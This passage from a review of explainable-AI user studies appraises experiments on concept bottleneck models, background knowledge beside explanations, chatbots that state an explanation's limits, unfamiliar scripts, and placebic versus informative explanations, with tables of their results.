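Developers can also build human concepts into the model itself. A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether named concepts are present and then bases its decision on those predictions. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested such models with dermatology experts and with people playing blackjack.

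The 12 experts each diagnosed ten skin conditions with help from a model that used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". They were right in 78.3 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for the model alone. However, no expert worked without the model or without seeing the concepts, so the difference may be due only to their own expertise.

The blackjack study had 104 participants and a better control, because some of them saw only the model's suggested move. Others also saw the model's concepts, such as the total of their cards. The table gives the share of moves that matched an established strategy guide.

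| Model | Suggested move only | Move and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and only in a one-sided test, which assumes that concepts cannot worsen people's performance. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. The eight groups averaged 13 people each. Some groups could also edit the concepts and watch the model's suggestion change, but none of these matched the 91 percent accuracy of the group that could only view the concepts. Even that group would have done better by copying the accurate model, which was right for almost 99 percent of its test images.

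When participants corrected the concepts, the concepts became more accurate in most groups, but the model's decisions generally did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models often weight the same concepts differently. A dermatologist who reads "scale" in an explanation may therefore think of its medical significance, while the model gives it a different weight or almost none.

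*Outcome-Explorer* (2021), which presents an interface for exploring a causal model, offers some evidence that causal knowledge helps users. In a study with 18 non-experts, participants understood the model better with this interface than with the alternative, but they trusted both equally. The researchers suggest that one study could not overcome the bad experiences several participants had had with automated systems. The two interfaces may also have differed in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from causal knowledge.

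### Knowledge beside the explanation

Developers can also present background knowledge next to an unchanged explanation. Dikmen and Burns (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Domain Knowledge on Trust in Explainable AI and Task Performance*. Non-experts invested in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. One group also received domain knowledge about why each factor matters. For example, they might learn that a borrower with large existing debts has less money left for repayments.

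The people with this information relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, and they reported less trust in it. Ford and Keane (2022) summarise the result in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* as better performance at the expense of trust. But Dikmen and Burns found no difference in overall investment performance.

The loss of trust was probably a benefit, because the assistant made mistakes. If trust had been the measure of success, the loss would have counted as a failure. Background knowledge can also be useful without describing the model correctly. In this experiment, the notes were about lending, and people could use them to notice when the assistant's advice made no sense.

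In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023) built a display for doctors using a model that predicts whether a patient newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. The display showed relevant passages from the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines next to the prediction and its most important features.

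Four medical experts discussed the display, using 20 typical patients as examples. All saw value in connecting the predicted risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guidelines. One was surprised to learn of a link between coeliac disease and abdominal pain in people with diabetes. Another asked how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease.

A doctor who asks that question may have found a fault in the model. But a display that finds a passage for every feature could also make an accidental correlation look medically sound.

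The experts also asked for information the model did not have. One wanted to see the patient's eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, although the model used only diagnosis codes, age group and sex. Showing it would probably help a doctor assess the patient, but it would not explain the prediction, and the doctor might wrongly assume the model had used it.

Chari and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether the display improved anyone's decisions. Three of them analysed the experts' comments and grouped them into themes. The comments are a good source of ideas about what doctors want, but four people's reactions to a prototype are weak evidence that it would help doctors.

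Finding the right passages was also difficult. For 71 questions about diseases, the top answer from BERT, a language model from 2018, was relevant 46.8 percent of the time. Adding medical knowledge to the search raised the best result from any model to only 47.3 percent. For six questions about drugs, the best model reached 94.7 percent, perhaps because the guidelines mention drugs by name. Current language models would probably do much better, but whoever builds such a display still has to check that the passages fit the patient.

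People may also need to know what an explanation leaves out. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people and found that they often invented an answer when an explanation did not contain one. Some inferred a feature's importance from the shape of a curve that showed how the prediction changes with that feature.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 316 participants and a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Some participants saw only an explanation and a short note on what it showed. Others could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation could not answer their question. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied another explanation that could. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. The correct response to six of the questions was "cannot tell", because the explanation did not contain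 the answer. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Explanation and type of question | Explanation only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot also supplies another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature attribution, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve for one feature, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The scores of participants with a chatbot rose on the answerable questions, which would not have happened if they had simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. Some of the gain may come from extra practice, though, because they spent more time on the study (about 16 minutes compared with 10) and had to ask at least ten questions during the practice phase.

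The experiment by Xuan and colleagues shows that information beside an explanation can greatly change what people conclude from it. Participants were given knowledge about explanations, not about credit, so the experiment does not test background knowledge in the usual sense. It also suggests a risk in using background knowledge to remove options from advice, because people who don't know about a constraint may conclude that the model would have rejected the options it removed.

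### What readers already know

An explanation can only remind people of facts they have learned. Ford and Keane studied this by showing 96 English speakers handwritten digits that a neural network had classified. Some were ordinary digits, and others were from Kannada, an Indian script the participants were not expected to know. Each classification came with three similar images from the training data as an explanation. Participants rated how correct the classification was and how helpful they found the explanation.

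| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications recognised | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors recognised | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness for correct classifications, 1 to 5 | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness for errors, 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages leave out neutral ratings. Among participants who took a position on an error in Kannada, more than half accepted it as correct. Yet they found the explanations for these errors slightly more helpful than the explanations for errors with familiar digits. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two scripts.

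Knowing a script includes knowing how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different digit. Anyone who grew up with Arabic numerals, for example, can see that a looped 2 is still a 2. Participants received an average image of each Kannada digit before they started, but a single image doesn't show how much variation is acceptable. Ford and Keane suggest adding this information to explanations for non-experts, which would be a good test of background knowledge, but they did not try it.

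The study cannot show whether the similar images helped or harmed, because everyone in it received explanations. Earlier research by the same group, using only familiar digits, found that such images made people judge errors as less wrong. The Kannada digits may also have been harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, although the researchers matched the two sets for visual similarity.

There is some evidence that experts and non-experts respond differently to the same explanation. Ford and Keane describe a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations increased trust in a decision-support system among experts but not among non-experts. The experts may have supplied the missing background knowledge themselves. If so, a test on experts could underestimate how much adding that knowledge would help non-experts.

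### Explanations without content

People sometimes accept a reason just because it is phrased as one. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues reported that people often agreed to a small favour even when the reason given was uninformative. Researchers call such explanations placebic, after the medical placebo. A control group that receives placebic explanations is stricter than one that receives none, because both groups in the study then get a message but only one group's message contains new information.

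Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used such a control in a task about Social Security, the US public pension. People can start it at any age from 62 to 70, and waiting increases the monthly payment. The 189 participants tried to choose the best starting age for a series of fictional people, given facts such as how long each would live.

After each of ten practice cases, one group saw only the best answer. A second group saw the answer with a placebic explanation, for example that starting at 70 gives this person the most money in the long run. A third group saw the answer with an informative explanation, for example that someone with a long life ahead should wait because the monthly payments will be higher. All groups then solved ten cases without help.

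| | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice | 3.23 years | 3.36 years | 2.95 years |
| Average error in the test | 2.87 years | 3.05 years | 2.52 years |

The informative explanations reduced the test error by about half a year, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, compared with the placebic ones. The difference in error from the group without explanations was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.073), but the difference in the bonus participants earned for accuracy was significant (p = 0.036).

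The two groups that received explanations were almost equally satisfied with the program. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, and a statistical test confirmed that it was smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale. Satisfaction was also nearly unrelated to how well people did. Measuring only satisfaction would therefore not have shown the benefit.

Ratings are sometimes more informative than this. Participants rated the informative explanations as 0.3 standard deviations more helpful than the others, although this difference could be due to chance. People who made smaller errors also gave higher helpfulness ratings, but people who do well may credit the explanation regardless of what it contained.

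Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, found a similar pattern with chess puzzles. The informative explanations named the tactic behind a recommended move, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. The placebic ones said only that the move was the best. People later took a test without help, in which quicker solutions with fewer moves scored higher. The average score was 0.129 after informative explanations, 0.102 after placebic ones and 0.110 after none.

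Only the difference between informative and placebic explanations was significant. Ratings of satisfaction and of the explanations' usefulness did not differ significantly. The placebic group did well in practice, when the program recommended moves, but got worse when it had to play alone.

This experiment is weaker than the one on pensions. Shymanski and colleagues removed unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts, which left 208 of 371 test attempts by 70 people. If one kind of explanation led more people to give up, removing unfinished attempts would hide that effect. Each new message also briefly blurred the rest of the screen, which may have annoyed the groups that received explanations.

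The pension experiment is close to a direct test of background knowledge, although neither study was designed as one. The informative explanations mostly added knowledge of how the pension works, and people used it to solve new cases. However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand to match the calculator that determined the correct answers, so the pension and the model had the same rules. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a model has learned something false and an explanation gives the true rule instead.

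Other studies confirm that ratings reveal little. In the blackjack experiment, people who had seen no concepts rated the quality of the accurate model's explanations at 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.78 by those who had seen them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study of Shapley values likewise found that participants were more confident but performed no better.

### What the studies measured

The table sets out the comparison in each study and its main result.

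| Study | What differed | Performance or behaviour | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trees | ontology or not | more correct answers about the tree | higher |
| Invented world | plausible or closest examples | less learning from plausible ones | no difference |
| Healthcare advice | explanation or none | advice had more weight | not a test of the ontology |
| Blackjack | concepts shown or not | slightly better moves | little difference |
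| Causal interface | two interfaces | better understanding of the model | equal trust |
| Lending simulation | facts about lending or none | less reliance on wrong advice, same overall performance | lower trust |
| Kidney disease | no comparison | not measured | favourable comments |
| Credit limit | limits of the explanation stated or not | fewer unsupported conclusions | not a test of knowledge about credit |
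| Handwritten digits | familiar or unfamiliar script | more errors noticed in the familiar script | equal trust |
| Pensions | informative or placebic explanation | smaller errors | equal satisfaction |
| Chess | informative or placebic explanation | higher scores | no significant difference |

The research on surrogate trees provides the strongest direct evidence that background knowledge helps users, since the researchers varied the use of an ontology and kept the task and the type of explanation the same. But the participants answered questions about the trees, so how much their answers show about their understanding of the original model depends on how closely the trees match it. The pension and chess studies tested understanding harder, because people had to apply what they had learned to new cases instead of reading an answer off a tree. However, those studies support informative explanations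 in general, and explanations with background knowledge are only one kind.

Performance and ratings changed in the same direction in the study of surrogate trees, but often did not in other studies. In the lending simulation, people given the extra facts reported less trust in the assistant and relied less on its wrong advice, but their overall performance was no different. A developer who looked only at ratings would have seen no benefit in the pension study and a disadvantage in the lending one.

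None of these experiments tested the most common use of background knowledge in contrastive explanations, which is to rule out changes that a person cannot make. In the closest task, people looked for an action in a surrogate tree, but the ontology only changed which features the tree used and did not exclude impossible actions. The GAM Coach study let people set their own limits, but it had no control group. A direct test could put people in the position of a refused applicant and give them advice from ReasonX, with and without a constraint on age and a minimum loan. Researchers would then count how many people choose a change that the applicant could make and that the bank's own model would accept.
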